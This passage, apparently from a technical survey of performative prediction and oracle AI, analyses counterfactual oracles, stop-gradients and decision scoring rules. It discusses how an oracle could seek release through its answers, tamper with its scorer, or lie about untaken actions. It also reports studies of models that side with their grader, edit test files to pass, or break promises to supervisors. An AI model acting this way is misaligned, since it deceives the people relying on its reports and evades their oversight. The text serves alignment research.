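The blind predictor got worse as it learned. In about three runs in ten, its answer drifted down to −5, the lowest allowed, and without that limit it would have kept falling indefinitely. The version with 11 possible answers missed the cheating answer, 2.5, only because it wasn't on the list. With 101 possible answers, the predictor found −2.5, the best legitimate answer, which has a loss of 0.25. But it also found 2.5 and gave only that answer from then on.

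The counterfactual oracle quickly converged to 1, the average outcome when the system publishes a zero. Answering 2.5 would not have improved its score, since nobody sees the answer in the rounds that are scored. Its published answers were off by 1 on average, just as the company forecasts were too low. If the system had published a 4 during erasures, the oracle would have learned to answer 4. A designer who uses erasure therefore also has to decide what people see in place of the erased answer.

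Erasure removes the reward for searching out dangerous answers, but the counterfactual oracle can still give one by accident, because the design has no way to detect and block them. If the true answer for the unread world happened to be 2.5, the oracle would give it, and people would read it nine times out of ten.

### The scorer and the single episode

The argument so far assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, suggests keeping the scorer very simple. The scorer holds the answer in isolated storage until someone who hasn't seen it has recorded the outcome, then measures the distance between the answer and the outcome.

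In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objected that the score still comes from a physical machine, which the oracle might be able to affect. Turner argued that if safety depends on that machine being hard to hack, people are again running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. One reply was that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its error, doesn't push the model towards hacking the scorer. The danger would come from a model that had developed a different aim during training, and ruling this out is a separate problem called inner alignment.

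That reply shifts the difficulty to the model's aim, which is hard to check. A model that aims for a small error and one that aims for a good score behave identically until one of them gets a chance to tamper. Even the model that aims for a small error might try to change the outcome to fit its answer if it escaped its isolation. Participants in the discussion concluded that training would have to produce a system that reduces its error while treating the outcome as beyond its influence, even when it isn't. Dai first wrote that a secure scorer makes hacking impossible, but later added a note withdrawing this claim.

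The oracle must also optimize only for reward in the current episode. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the design, imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same request to be released, which somebody eventually reads. Armstrong replied that the oracle gets no reward for this, because its episode ends before anyone reads the message. The commenter asked whether he was just assuming that the AI would behave well. He answered that the designers choose the reward, so they can define it for one episode at a time and train the oracle on that.

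How well this works depends on the training method. One participant in the discussion of Dai's post described a method that scrambles a model's parameters after every failure and leaves them alone after every success. Each update uses only the result of the current episode, but the models that last are the ones that keep succeeding, including any that use one episode to make the next one easier. Another participant said that most methods in current use converge on maximizing reward within an episode. Evolutionary methods, which keep the models that do best over many episodes, might not.

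Another objection applies even if the oracle doesn't care about later episodes. Suppose an oracle treats its own choice as evidence about what similar oracles have already done. If it writes a message that would get oracles released, it should think it more likely that an earlier oracle did the same, was freed, and will soon release it, before the operators shut it down. The message causes none of this, but writing it raises the reward the oracle expects. The proof above leaves out this kind of reasoning.

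### Other oracles

After an erasure, the user still has no answer and may be tempted to ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because, if the first oracle predicts that the user will ask a second one, its best answer describes a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

The company with a baseline of 6 shows how quickly this undoes the design. Suppose erasures are rare and the second oracle, which has no third oracle behind it, answers 6. People read this and the company earns 7.8, so the first oracle's best answer is about 7.8. If there is a third oracle, the first should answer about 8.88. If there is always another oracle to ask, each should answer 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was meant to avoid.

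*Underspecification of Oracle AI* finds the same regress when there is only one oracle and it is told to predict as if it didn't exist. The question itself is good evidence that people want an oracle's answer, so the oracle predicts that they would build another one and ask that. The answers then pass back along the imagined chain until they reach a fixed point.

A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that the oracle should assume people will also ignore all its future answers. Armstrong preferred to limit repeated questions. If each answer has a one in ten chance of being erased, the chance of five erasures in a row is 1 in 100,000. All the oracle's answers would describe that unlikely case, in which the person asking would by then be frustrated and probably behaving oddly.

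Separate owners can cause the problem even if none of them asks the same question twice. A commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups, each with its own counterfactual oracle for the stock market and its own random draws. When one group's draw hides an answer, the other groups' answers are still public, so each oracle learns from episodes that the others have influenced. The commenter expected this to produce manipulative predictions.

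Suppose two such oracles in the toy economy each have their answers erased one time in ten, independently, and investors react to one published forecast just as they would to two identical ones. Both oracles then settle on about 9.5 for the company with a baseline of 6, or about 10.4 if answers are erased one time in a hundred. Neither oracle is manipulating anyone, since neither can affect the episodes that determine its own score, but their users get something close to the self-fulfilling forecast and may mistake it for the unread forecast. The groups could prevent this by sharing a single random draw, if they knew about each other and agreed.

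### Learning from the erased episodes

Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula gives the oracle a reward of zero whenever people read its answer. The zeros make no difference to an oracle that already knows how to maximise its expected reward. One critic pointed out that they might badly mislead a system still learning from its record of questions, answers and rewards, since a perfect answer gets a zero almost every time. The critic added that if erasures were rare enough, a learner trying out answers at random might come across an escape message before it had learned anything useful.

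In the rain example from the discussion of scoring, an honest report of 70% earns 0.08 more on average than a report of 50%. If the system hides the answer in one episode out of a hundred and records a reward of zero for the other episodes, the average difference shrinks to 0.0008 per episode, and the learner has to detect it among rewards that are nearly all zero.

Dai suggested leaving those episodes out of the training. The critic agreed that this would solve the problem, and reported that Armstrong thought the zeros were either equivalent to skipping the episodes or, at worst, would slow learning. Both of Armstrong's experiments skipped them. The company network received no feedback when people read its answer, and the later simulation updated its average only after erasures.

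The critic also doubted that the design was new, arguing that a developer could train a model in isolation, freeze it, and then let people read its answers. Dai replied with an argument from Paul Christiano, who had developed a similar idea for supervising AI systems.

In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes an automated system that makes decisions needing human feedback. For each decision, the system has a probability of perhaps 0.001% of consulting a person, who can take a long time to reply. In every case it predicts what the person would say if consulted, and acts on the prediction. A system that made a million decisions a day would consult its supervisors about ten times a day. Christiano wouldn't reduce the probability to zero, because the supervisors need practice and the system needs examples.

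*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains what the coin adds to ordinary training. A model trained once and then frozen can fail because the world changes, or because it relied on a pattern that held only in the training data. Christiano proposes to keep training the model during use, on cases chosen at random after it has handled them. If the model can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't treat them differently from the rest, so a model that behaves well in training must also behave well in use. He thinks most applications don't need this much, and doubts that researchers will ever have to choose the cases with a cryptographic random number generator.

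For a counterfactual oracle, this guarantee covers everything up to the moment of the answer. After that, training and use differ by design, because people read the answers in use but not in training. The oracle's published answers are therefore as accurate as its erased ones about what would happen if nobody read them, but the guarantee doesn't cover what happens once people do. The guarantee also holds only on average. If one answer in a hundred is erased, people would on average read 99 examples of a rare harmful answer before the scoring caught one.

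### Questions about an unread world

Heitzig objects that anyone who has read the answer knows that its premise is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a situation the reader is not in. He proposes that the oracle report a range instead. If higher predictions lead to higher outcomes, and people react to a range no more strongly than to the numbers in it, the range runs from the outcome without any information to the fixed point reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast. For the company with a baseline of 6, the range would be 6 to 10.5. A counterfactual oracle reports only the 6, and publishing that forecast leads to a profit of 7.8, which is within the range. To calculate the range, however, Heitzig's oracle has to predict how people would react to answers it never gives.

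For some questions, the user wants to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. Armstrong offered prizes for such questions in *Contest* (2019). His own example was choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The users commit to picking two teams at random if the answer is erased, funding both for a year and comparing the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others.

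Dai proposed asking the oracle which posts would be most popular on a research forum in some future period if nobody saw its answer. Researchers could then read their own future work early. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best entries all used the oracle in roughly this way, to find out what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. Such a prediction doesn't need to stay accurate after people have read it, because it is valuable for the work it contains.

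These questions make the user depend on whoever controls the world in which the answer goes unread. In another entry, the users promise that if the oracle stays silent, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. They ask the oracle to predict this message. The entry's author then saw that a hostile AI that came to power during a week of silence could write the message, and an accurate oracle would deliver it to people in a world where that AI didn't yet exist. By passing messages from one oracle to the next, such an AI could reach people much further in the past.

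A partial fix from the discussion is for everyone to stop using oracles for *N* days whenever an erasure hides a prediction about the next *N* days, with an insurance fund compensating the customers. This prevents the relay, but a hostile AI could still reach back one step. To do so, it would have to spend effort in its own world for the sake of a world it will never see, and nobody in the discussion knew whether it would.

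Bengio and colleagues, who in 2026 named a similar idea among their inspirations, leave out the random draw. They train their predictor on a fixed set of data, and the consequences of its published predictions never affect the training run that produced it or the developers' choice among its saved versions. A later run may include those consequences as ordinary observations. The predictor can then estimate what would happen if people read a given answer, and if several answers would come true, separate software chooses among them by written rules that outsiders can inspect. Unlike erasure, this gives the user a prediction for the case in which people read the answer, but its accuracy depends on how well the predictor has learned from past data how people respond to new answers.

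### Erasure inside the planning model

Armstrong described another version in which the oracle is a sequence predictor, a system that predicts the next observation from the record so far. After an erasure, a special signal enters the record, and the oracle always predicts as if that signal had just appeared. Running the oracle with and without the signal also gives an estimate of how much the answer would change the outcome.

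The oracle in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) always shows its real answers. Holtman describes the system with two models. The first, the learning world, represents reality, where the oracle displays its answers on a screen and records what happens next. A learning component uses this record to produce a function that predicts how the world develops. The oracle uses that function to build the second model, the planning world, an internal simulation in which it works out which answer to give.

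In Holtman's planning world, people always see a blank screen, which is its one deliberate difference from the real world. For each possible answer, the oracle simulates two time steps in the planning world and rates the answer by how well it describes the result. It then displays the best-rated answer on the real screen. A manipulative answer has no advantage, because the simulated people never see it.

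Holtman's approach gives up no episodes, and every user gets an answer. The record therefore contains no case of a user seeing a blank screen, so he has to trust the learned function about what would happen then. He regards Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as a kind of experiment that supplies the missing cases.

As a substitute, Holtman suggests using earlier episodes in which people received the answer to some other question. Investors learn as little about a company's profit from an answer about rainfall as from a blank screen, so their behaviour after reading it should be a fair guide to what they would do without an answer. This works less well when the questions are related, or when people who are used to getting forecasts would react to a missing one, for instance by consulting a second oracle. Holtman notes that a second oracle would also make the answers harder to interpret in his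 design.

A mistake in the function that Holtman's design learns could also go unnoticed for a long time. The real outcome always follows a displayed answer, so if the outcome doesn't match the prediction, the function might be wrong, or people might only have reacted to what they read. To find out which, the operators would have to blank the real screen now and then. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, a wrong belief about what happens when nobody reads the answer leads to a bad score at the next erasure.

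## Blocking gradients through the outcome

A counterfactual oracle learns only from the few episodes in which nobody reads its answer. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss a training method that uses every episode. People read each answer, the outcome follows, and the predictor receives its usual proper score, but the training adjusts the predictor as if its report had not affected the outcome. Where this works, the report is still accurate after people have read it.

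### Fitting the outcome and moving it

Gradient ascent improves a report in small steps. At each step it calculates how the score would change if the report were slightly higher, then moves the report in whichever direction raises the score. For a yes-or-no event, the expected score is *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)) = *G*(*p*) + *g*(*p*)(*f*(*p*) − *p*), and its derivative is

d*S*/d*p* = *g*′(*p*)(*f*(*p*) − *p*) + *g*(*p*) *f*′(*p*)

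The term *g*′(*p*)(*f*(*p*) − *p*) comes from fitting the report to the outcome. Since *G* curves upward, *g*′ is positive for the usual scores, so this term raises a report that is too low and lowers one that is too high. The term *g*(*p*) *f*′(*p*) comes from moving the outcome. It is the report's influence, *f*′, multiplied by the gain in score from a higher probability. This term usually isn't zero, even when the report is perfectly accurate.

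In the earlier example where each extra 10 points in the report raise the probability by 2 points and the only fixed point is 80%, the quadratic score gives these values:

| Report | Resulting probability | Fitting term | Moving term | Full derivative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 85% | 81% | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 82% | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
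| 95% | 83% | −0.48 | 0.36 | −0.12 |

Training on the full derivative stops at a report of 90%, which maximises the score. A report of 80% is accurate, but the moving term still pushes it upward.

A stop-gradient is an instruction in the training code that leaves a number unchanged but treats it as a constant when calculating derivatives. TensorFlow and PyTorch both include one. Applying it to *f*(*p*) removes the moving term and leaves *g*′(*p*)(*f*(*p*) − *p*), which is zero only when the report equals the resulting probability. In the table, training now stops at 80%.

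With a stop-gradient, the designer's choice of score also matters much less. The scores built from *G*(*p*) = *p*² and *G*(*p*) = (1 − *p*)² gave a predictor opposite preferences about the bank run. Both scores have *g*′ = 2, so with a stop-gradient they train the predictor identically.

### Stable reports

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it minimises its error on the data it brings about. For a predictor with a proper score, a report *p*\* is stable if no other report would have a higher expected score with the outcome probabilities held fixed at *f*(*p*\*).

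Under a strictly proper score, a report *p*\* is stable if and only if it is a fixed point, meaning *p*\* = *f*(*p*\*). If the outcome probabilities are held fixed at *f*(*p*\*), the report *f*(*p*\*) has a higher expected score than any other, so *p*\* is the best report exactly when it equals *f*(*p*\*).

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe the same condition as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses the report to match the oracle's beliefs, and the other updates the beliefs to match what would happen after that report. If neither part can do better by changing only its own choice, the report is a fixed point. This result depends on the two parts choosing simultaneously. If the reporting part could choose first and count on the beliefs being updated to match, it would pick the score-maximising report.

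### When training reaches a fixed point

The simplest procedure is repeated risk minimisation. The predictor publishes a report, observes the resulting probability, and next time gives the report that would have scored best against that probability. With a strictly proper score, the new report is just the probability observed last time:

*p*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*p*ₜ)

In the 80% example, a predictor that starts at 50% moves to 74%, then 78.8%, then 79.8%. The same procedure leads to the forecast of 10.5 in the toy economy of fictional companies.

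This procedure converges from any starting point if the steepest slope of *f* is below 1 in absolute value, because each round shrinks the distance to the fixed point. If *f* is steeper in some places, the procedure still converges to any fixed point where the slope is between −1 and 1, provided it starts nearby. It can fail if the slope is exactly −1. For example, if *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, a predictor that starts at 30% alternates between 30% and 70% forever.

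Repeated gradient ascent takes a small step towards the observed probability each time, using the derivative with the moving term removed. For a yes-or-no event, it can still converge when the probability reacts strongly against the report. Suppose the fixed point is 50%, and each extra point in the report lowers the probability by 1.5 points. Repeated risk minimisation goes from 51% to 48.5% and then to 52.25%, moving further from 50% each time. A predictor that moves only a fifth of the way goes from 51% to 50.5% and halves its remaining error at every step. Small steps don't help if each extra point in the report raises the probability by more than one point, because the observed probability is then on the same side of the fixed point as the report but further away, so each step increases the error.

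Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with more outcomes, gradient ascent converges if it starts nearby and the report's influence is small enough. The upper limit on that influence depends on how evenly *G* curves in different directions, and is again 1 for the quadratic score.

Larger models are harder to stabilise. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies models with many parameters, using a number ρ that combines the strength of the model's influence with the shape of its loss. Retraining converges quickly when ρ is below 1. Just above 1, finding a stable model is as hard in general as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This holds even for a quadratic loss and straight-line reactions. But for a single probability and a continuous *f*, it's easy to close in on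 a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval that contains one.

If people act on a cutoff, there may be no fixed point. In the Covid-19 example, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100%, and each is completely wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives the example of schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

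### Ordinary training already has the block

A developer who trains a predictor on observed outcomes usually doesn't need to add a stop-gradient. Suppose the predictor reports *p*, people react, and the event happens (recorded as 1) or doesn't (0). The training program adjusts the report to score better against that record. It has no formula connecting the report to the outcome, so it can't calculate the moving term.

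Under the quadratic score, the derivative is 4(1 − *p*) if the event happens and −4*p* if it doesn't. If the event has probability *f*(*p*), these average to 4(*f*(*p*) − *p*), which is the fitting term. In the example, when the report is 90%, the event happens 82% of the time. The derivative is 0.4 in those cases and −3.6 in the other 18%, which averages to −0.32, as in the table. Single outcomes make the steps noisy, so developers have to shrink them over time for the report to settle.

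The training program needs an explicit stop-gradient when it contains a formula for how the report affects the outcome, for instance because it simulates the readers. A predictor that uses an internal model of the world to adjust its report might need one too.

A result from online learning applies even if the reports never settle. Regret is the difference between a predictor's total score and what the best alternative would have earned on the same outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues allow the alternative to know *f*(*p*) after each report, but not the outcome. They prove that if *f* is continuous and the scores stay within reasonable limits, average regret shrinks to zero exactly when the average error does. A predictor without long-run regret is therefore accurate in the long run, though it may move among several fixed points. The alternative is scored on outcomes that the predictor's own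 reports produced, which has the same effect as a stop-gradient. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) instead compare the predictor with the best single model, which lets them avoid any assumption about how people react. They prove that a random choice among the successive models of any no-regret method is stable on average. This is a weaker guarantee for a reader. In the Covid-19 example, choosing at random between 50% and a forecast just above it is stable, although the wave is certain after one forecast and impossible after the other.

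All these procedures can be slow because they need people to react to real predictions. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents a method that needs far fewer releases. For a model of a given size, the number of releases grows roughly with the logarithm of the required precision.

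### Honest about a bad outcome

A predictor trained this way reports honestly, but the outcome it predicts may still be harmful. In the bank-run example, the slope of *f* is 0.4 at the 10% fixed point, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%, so training moves away from 60% and settles at 10% or 90%. If the newspaper's first estimate is 59%, repeated risk minimisation brings it within half a percentage point of 10% after 23 rounds. If the first estimate is 61%, the newspaper ends up predicting a 90% chance of a run, and its readers' reactions make that prediction correct.

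Nobody prefers 90%, and the predictor gains nothing by choosing it. A system might start with a low prediction if it was trained on quiet decades, or a high one if it was trained after a banking crisis. Once it has settled at 90%, the fitting term is zero, so training doesn't move the prediction, even though 10% would be just as accurate and much better for the depositors.

The process can also fail to settle at a more predictable fixed point. In Armstrong's simulation, the predictor that ignored its own influence never stayed at −2, although its error there would have been much smaller than at 4. When its report fell slightly below −2, the average outcome fell by more, so learning moved the report further from −2.

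Treutlein and Hudson prefer an oracle with a stop-gradient to one that maximises its score, because the first reports its true beliefs and doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal. They think a stop-gradient oracle could be safe if the only fixed point is safe, or if most fixed points are harmless. If the slope of *f* is below 1 everywhere, there is only one fixed point, but the person asking usually doesn't know *f*.

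They also warn that such an oracle might still optimise outcomes to find a fixed point. Next year's inflation happens only once, so the oracle can't publish a figure, watch the reaction and try again. It has to work out in advance which answer will still be correct after people read it. If publishing any ordinary answer would make that answer wrong, the oracle might settle on an unusual one that comes true only because it strongly influences its readers.

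Something similar can happen without a search. A person might often ask a predictor what they will do next and tend to follow the answer. Predictions that work well as suggestions come true, so the predictor repeats them. Each update only fits the prediction to what the person did, but together the updates make the person's habits more regular and easier to predict.

### Ways around the block

Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to steer outcomes although nobody ran a gradient through them:

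- The predictor searches among possible predictions and gives the one with the highest expected score, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to.
- Some process other than gradient descent selects the predictors that score best.
- A predictor trained only on historical data generalises to steering once it knows that people will react to its answers.
- Developers build powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradients.

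Some common training methods bypass the block because they don't need the derivative of the outcome. Policy-gradient training makes a model try different answers and raises the probability of those that earn more reward. If the predictor in the 80% example sometimes publishes 80% and sometimes 90%, its average scores are 0.680 and 0.692 respectively, so training shifts it towards 90%. Developers often train language models this way when they reward a whole written answer, including any reasoning before the final number. The same happens with a method that learns to estimate the average score of each possible report and then gives the report with the highest estimate. Armstrong's predictor with 101 possible answers worked like this and found the cheating answer.

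Both methods pick up the report's influence only if people react to the answers during training. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a possible fix called decoupled approval, which separates the action a system takes from the action that receives feedback. For a predictor, this could mean drawing two reports independently, publishing one, and scoring the other against the outcome. The scored report can't have influenced the outcome, so the predictor gains nothing by steering the outcome.

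Selection among models can undo the block even if each model learns by ordinary gradient steps. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this with a simple prediction task in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). At each step, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number loses all its randomness at the next step. The learner can therefore reduce its later errors by accepting a larger error now.

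Learners that used only gradient steps almost never took this opportunity. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made the distorted prediction. The loss function hadn't changed, but selection favoured learners that had already made their own future easier to predict. A search for good training settings could have the same effect if it compared total scores over a long period. A market could too, if companies whose forecasts influence events built up better accuracy records and attracted more customers.

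A second test had no outer selection process. A learner set to maximise only its immediate reward repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always added half a point to the current reward, while cooperating added a full point to the next one. A learner that ignored the future should have defected, but in three of five runs, a learner that estimated the value of each action kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so most of the times it cooperated, it also received the point it had earned by cooperating the step before. It therefore credited the current action with a benefit that the previous one had caused.

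Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner left the benefits of its choice to the next. In both small tests, rotation reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases. Rotation did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender. There, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of people using the service faster than ordinary training. The researchers had built this influence into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can strengthen it but does not measure how strong it is on real news sites.

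The routes through search and generalisation are harder to test for because the training data may not reveal them. No report changes the outcome in historical data, so a predictor that tries to match the outcome gives the same reports, and receives the same training updates, as one that tries to maximise its score. Their reports differ only when people start reacting to them. A stop-gradient during training does not prevent a finished model from comparing the scores of its possible answers. Removing the gradient may also fail to undo steering that a predictor has already learned, which Hudson tested in an experiment that also tried competition.

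### Whether trained models pursue their score

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides some evidence on whether training produces systems that pursue their score. An automated grader scores a language model's work in training, and the paper tests whether models do what they believe this grader rewards. Good behaviour alone can't settle this, because when the grader rewards helpfulness, a model that aims to please it acts the same as one that aims to help users.

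The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour showed whose wishes influenced the model more. The documents included both preferences because a model told only the grader's might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

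They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers or the law. When neither party was the grader, the results changed comparatively little.

In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

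Training a model to cheat also made it side more with the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version that cheated. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

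Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A developer who reads only the reasoning could miss these signs.

These results make it more plausible that a predictor trained with rewards would learn to pursue its score. The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. None of the models made forecasts under a proper scoring rule, and none could raise its score by changing the event it was predicting. To steer the outcome, a predictor would have to pursue its score and recognise that its report affects what happens.

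We can also learn little from the experiments about predictors trained only by gradient steps on recorded outcomes, since the o3 versions and the cheating models had all gone through reinforcement learning. A more direct test would be to train a predictor on historical data, then give two copies opposite beliefs about whether anyone reads their forecasts. If the predictor were trying to improve its score, the copy that believed it had readers should shift its reports away from the fixed point and towards whatever made the outcome easier to predict.

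## Conditional predictions and lies about actions not taken

A decision maker can ask for conditional predictions like those in the Covid-19 example, one for each action they might take after reading the answer, instead of asking what will happen. This changes the question, whereas a stop-gradient changes how the predictor learns and erasure changes which of its answers earn a score. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. A predictor might say that investing in solar has a two-thirds chance of making a profit and investing in wind has a two-fifths chance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also makes conditional predictions when it projects global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

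If a prediction can affect the outcome only through people's reaction to it, then a prediction conditional on a particular reaction cannot affect the outcome. For this to work, the decision maker has to describe the reaction in enough detail and include everyone who reacts, such as people who read a forecast and stay at home whatever the government decides.

### Ignoring the prediction as one of the actions

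Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle answers one of these conditional questions, namely what happens if the decision maker ignores the prediction. For the fictional company with a baseline of 6, the answer is a profit of 6. Conditional predictions can also cover other reactions. The profit is 7.8 if investors act on a forecast of 6, and 10.5 if they act on a forecast of 10.5. This helps with Heitzig's objection that the counterfactual answer describes a situation its reader is not in, since readers can look up the prediction for the reaction they intend.

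The counterfactual oracle does have the advantage that its answer can't affect the random draw that decides when everyone ignores that answer. A decision maker with a full set of conditional predictions compares them and picks an action, so the predictions determine which of them anyone can check.

### Lying about the better action

If the company invests in solar, nobody learns what wind would have earned, so nobody can score the prediction about wind. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) how a predictor can exploit this. In their example, as Hudson retells it, the good outcome has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. The predictor knows both numbers, and the decision maker takes whichever action has the higher reported chance. The predictor receives a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability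 it gave to the actual outcome, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | True chance of the good outcome | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | −0.562 |
| 50% | 60% | B | 25% | −0.815 |

An honest predictor gets A chosen and expects to score log 0.5, or −0.693. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes B. The predictor's report about B is honest, so the predictor expects to score 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75, or −0.562. The last row shows that exaggerating B's chances is a bad way to get B chosen, because the exaggerated prediction is the one that gets scored.

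The lie halves the decision maker's chance of the good outcome, and it doesn't show up in the predictor's record. When the predictor gives an action a 25% chance and the decision maker takes it, the good outcome follows a quarter of the time, as predicted. Boeken and colleagues imagine similar behaviour in a traffic forecast. If jams on one highway are hard to predict, the forecaster can announce a terrible jam there, and all the drivers take another road where traffic is easier to predict. Since nobody uses the highway, nobody finds out that the announcement was false.

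The predictor would still gain by getting B chosen even if B were much worse than A. If A had a 90% chance of the good outcome and B had 5%, honest reports about them would earn −0.325 and −0.199 on average. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) gives an example with more outcomes. The best action leads to one of *m* equally likely outcomes, and another action always leads to a bad one. Under the quadratic score, an honest prediction earns 1/*m* for the best action and 1 for the bad action. With ten outcomes, the predictor gains 0.9 by recommending the bad action.

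### The impossibility theorem

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single predictor if the decision maker follows the max rule, which means always taking the action whose predicted outcomes they like best. Specifically, no such scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when combined with the max rule. Under a quasi-strictly proper rule, reporting honestly on every action is one of the predictor's best options, and any equally good report leads to the truly best action and is accurate about that action.

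A scoring rule is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes or the actions doesn't change the scores. For example, a symmetric rule gives the same score to a correct prediction of a 75% chance of disaster as to a correct prediction of a 75% chance of success. The quadratic and logarithmic scores are symmetric.

A predictor scored only on its prediction for the chosen action can gain by lying about the other actions. Suppose action A has a 75% chance of the good outcome and action B has a 25% chance. Under a symmetric scoring rule, honest reports of 75% and 25% have the same expected score, because swapping the outcome labels turns one into the other. The predictor therefore loses nothing by claiming that A has a 20% chance so that B is chosen. If A's true chance is 70%, the predictor gains from this lie under any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, because 25% is further from 50% than 70%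 is.

The theorem requires less than full strict properness, which would also penalise every lie about actions not taken. No score can do that if the decision maker follows a deterministic rule, because a predictor has no incentive to be accurate about an action that will not be taken.

A score that isn't symmetric can be quasi-strictly proper. Suppose the score is built from *G*(*p*) = *p*², where *p* is the reported chance of the good outcome. This is the score that made a predictor of bank runs prefer the run. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest report scores 0.25 if the decision maker takes A and 0.0625 if they take B, so the predictor prefers that they take A.

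This works because the designer has specified in the score which outcome is good. That is easy when there are two outcomes, but a decision about interest rates has a vast number, and the designer would have to state how good each one is, including side effects that nobody has thought of. Hudson wants a symmetric score because people find it hard to specify their values, a well-known difficulty in AI alignment. With a symmetric score, the designer doesn't need to specify any values, and the decision maker only has to compare the predictions and choose.

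*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) places the example in a wider family of problems, in which a report is scored and also decides something else that matters to whoever makes it. Its own case is AI agents that state how confident they are and gain approval to act based on that statement.

### Taking every action some of the time

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) studies the problem in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In these markets, experts take turns revising a set of conditional predictions. The decision maker then takes the action that looks best, pays each expert for how much their revision improved the prediction for that action, and cancels the bets on the other actions.

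In the energy company example, the market currently gives solar a two-thirds chance of a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but knows that the true chance for solar is only one third. If the expert reports this, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing, having improved only the prediction for solar. If the expert tells the truth about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert's correction earns 2/9 of a point under the quadratic score. The lie raises the expert's score because the expert knew more than the market about solar but not about wind. This can happen even if solar is no easier to predict than wind.

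Chen and colleagues' solution is to take every action with some probability and divide the score by that probability. If φ(*a*) is the probability of taking action *a*, *pₐ* the prediction for it and *qₐ* the true probabilities of its outcomes, the expected score is

Σₐ φ(*a*) × *S*(*pₐ*, *qₐ*) / φ(*a*) = Σₐ *S*(*pₐ*, *qₐ*)

Because the probabilities cancel, the predictor's expected score is the same as if someone had tried every action and scored every prediction. The predictor can still influence which action the decision maker is likely to take, but doing so no longer affects its expected score.

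Suppose the decision maker in Othman and Sandholm's example takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the score is divided by the probability of the action taken, an honest predictor averages −1.255 and one that lies about A averages −1.479. Without the division, the honest predictor averages −0.680 and the liar −0.598, so random choice alone doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

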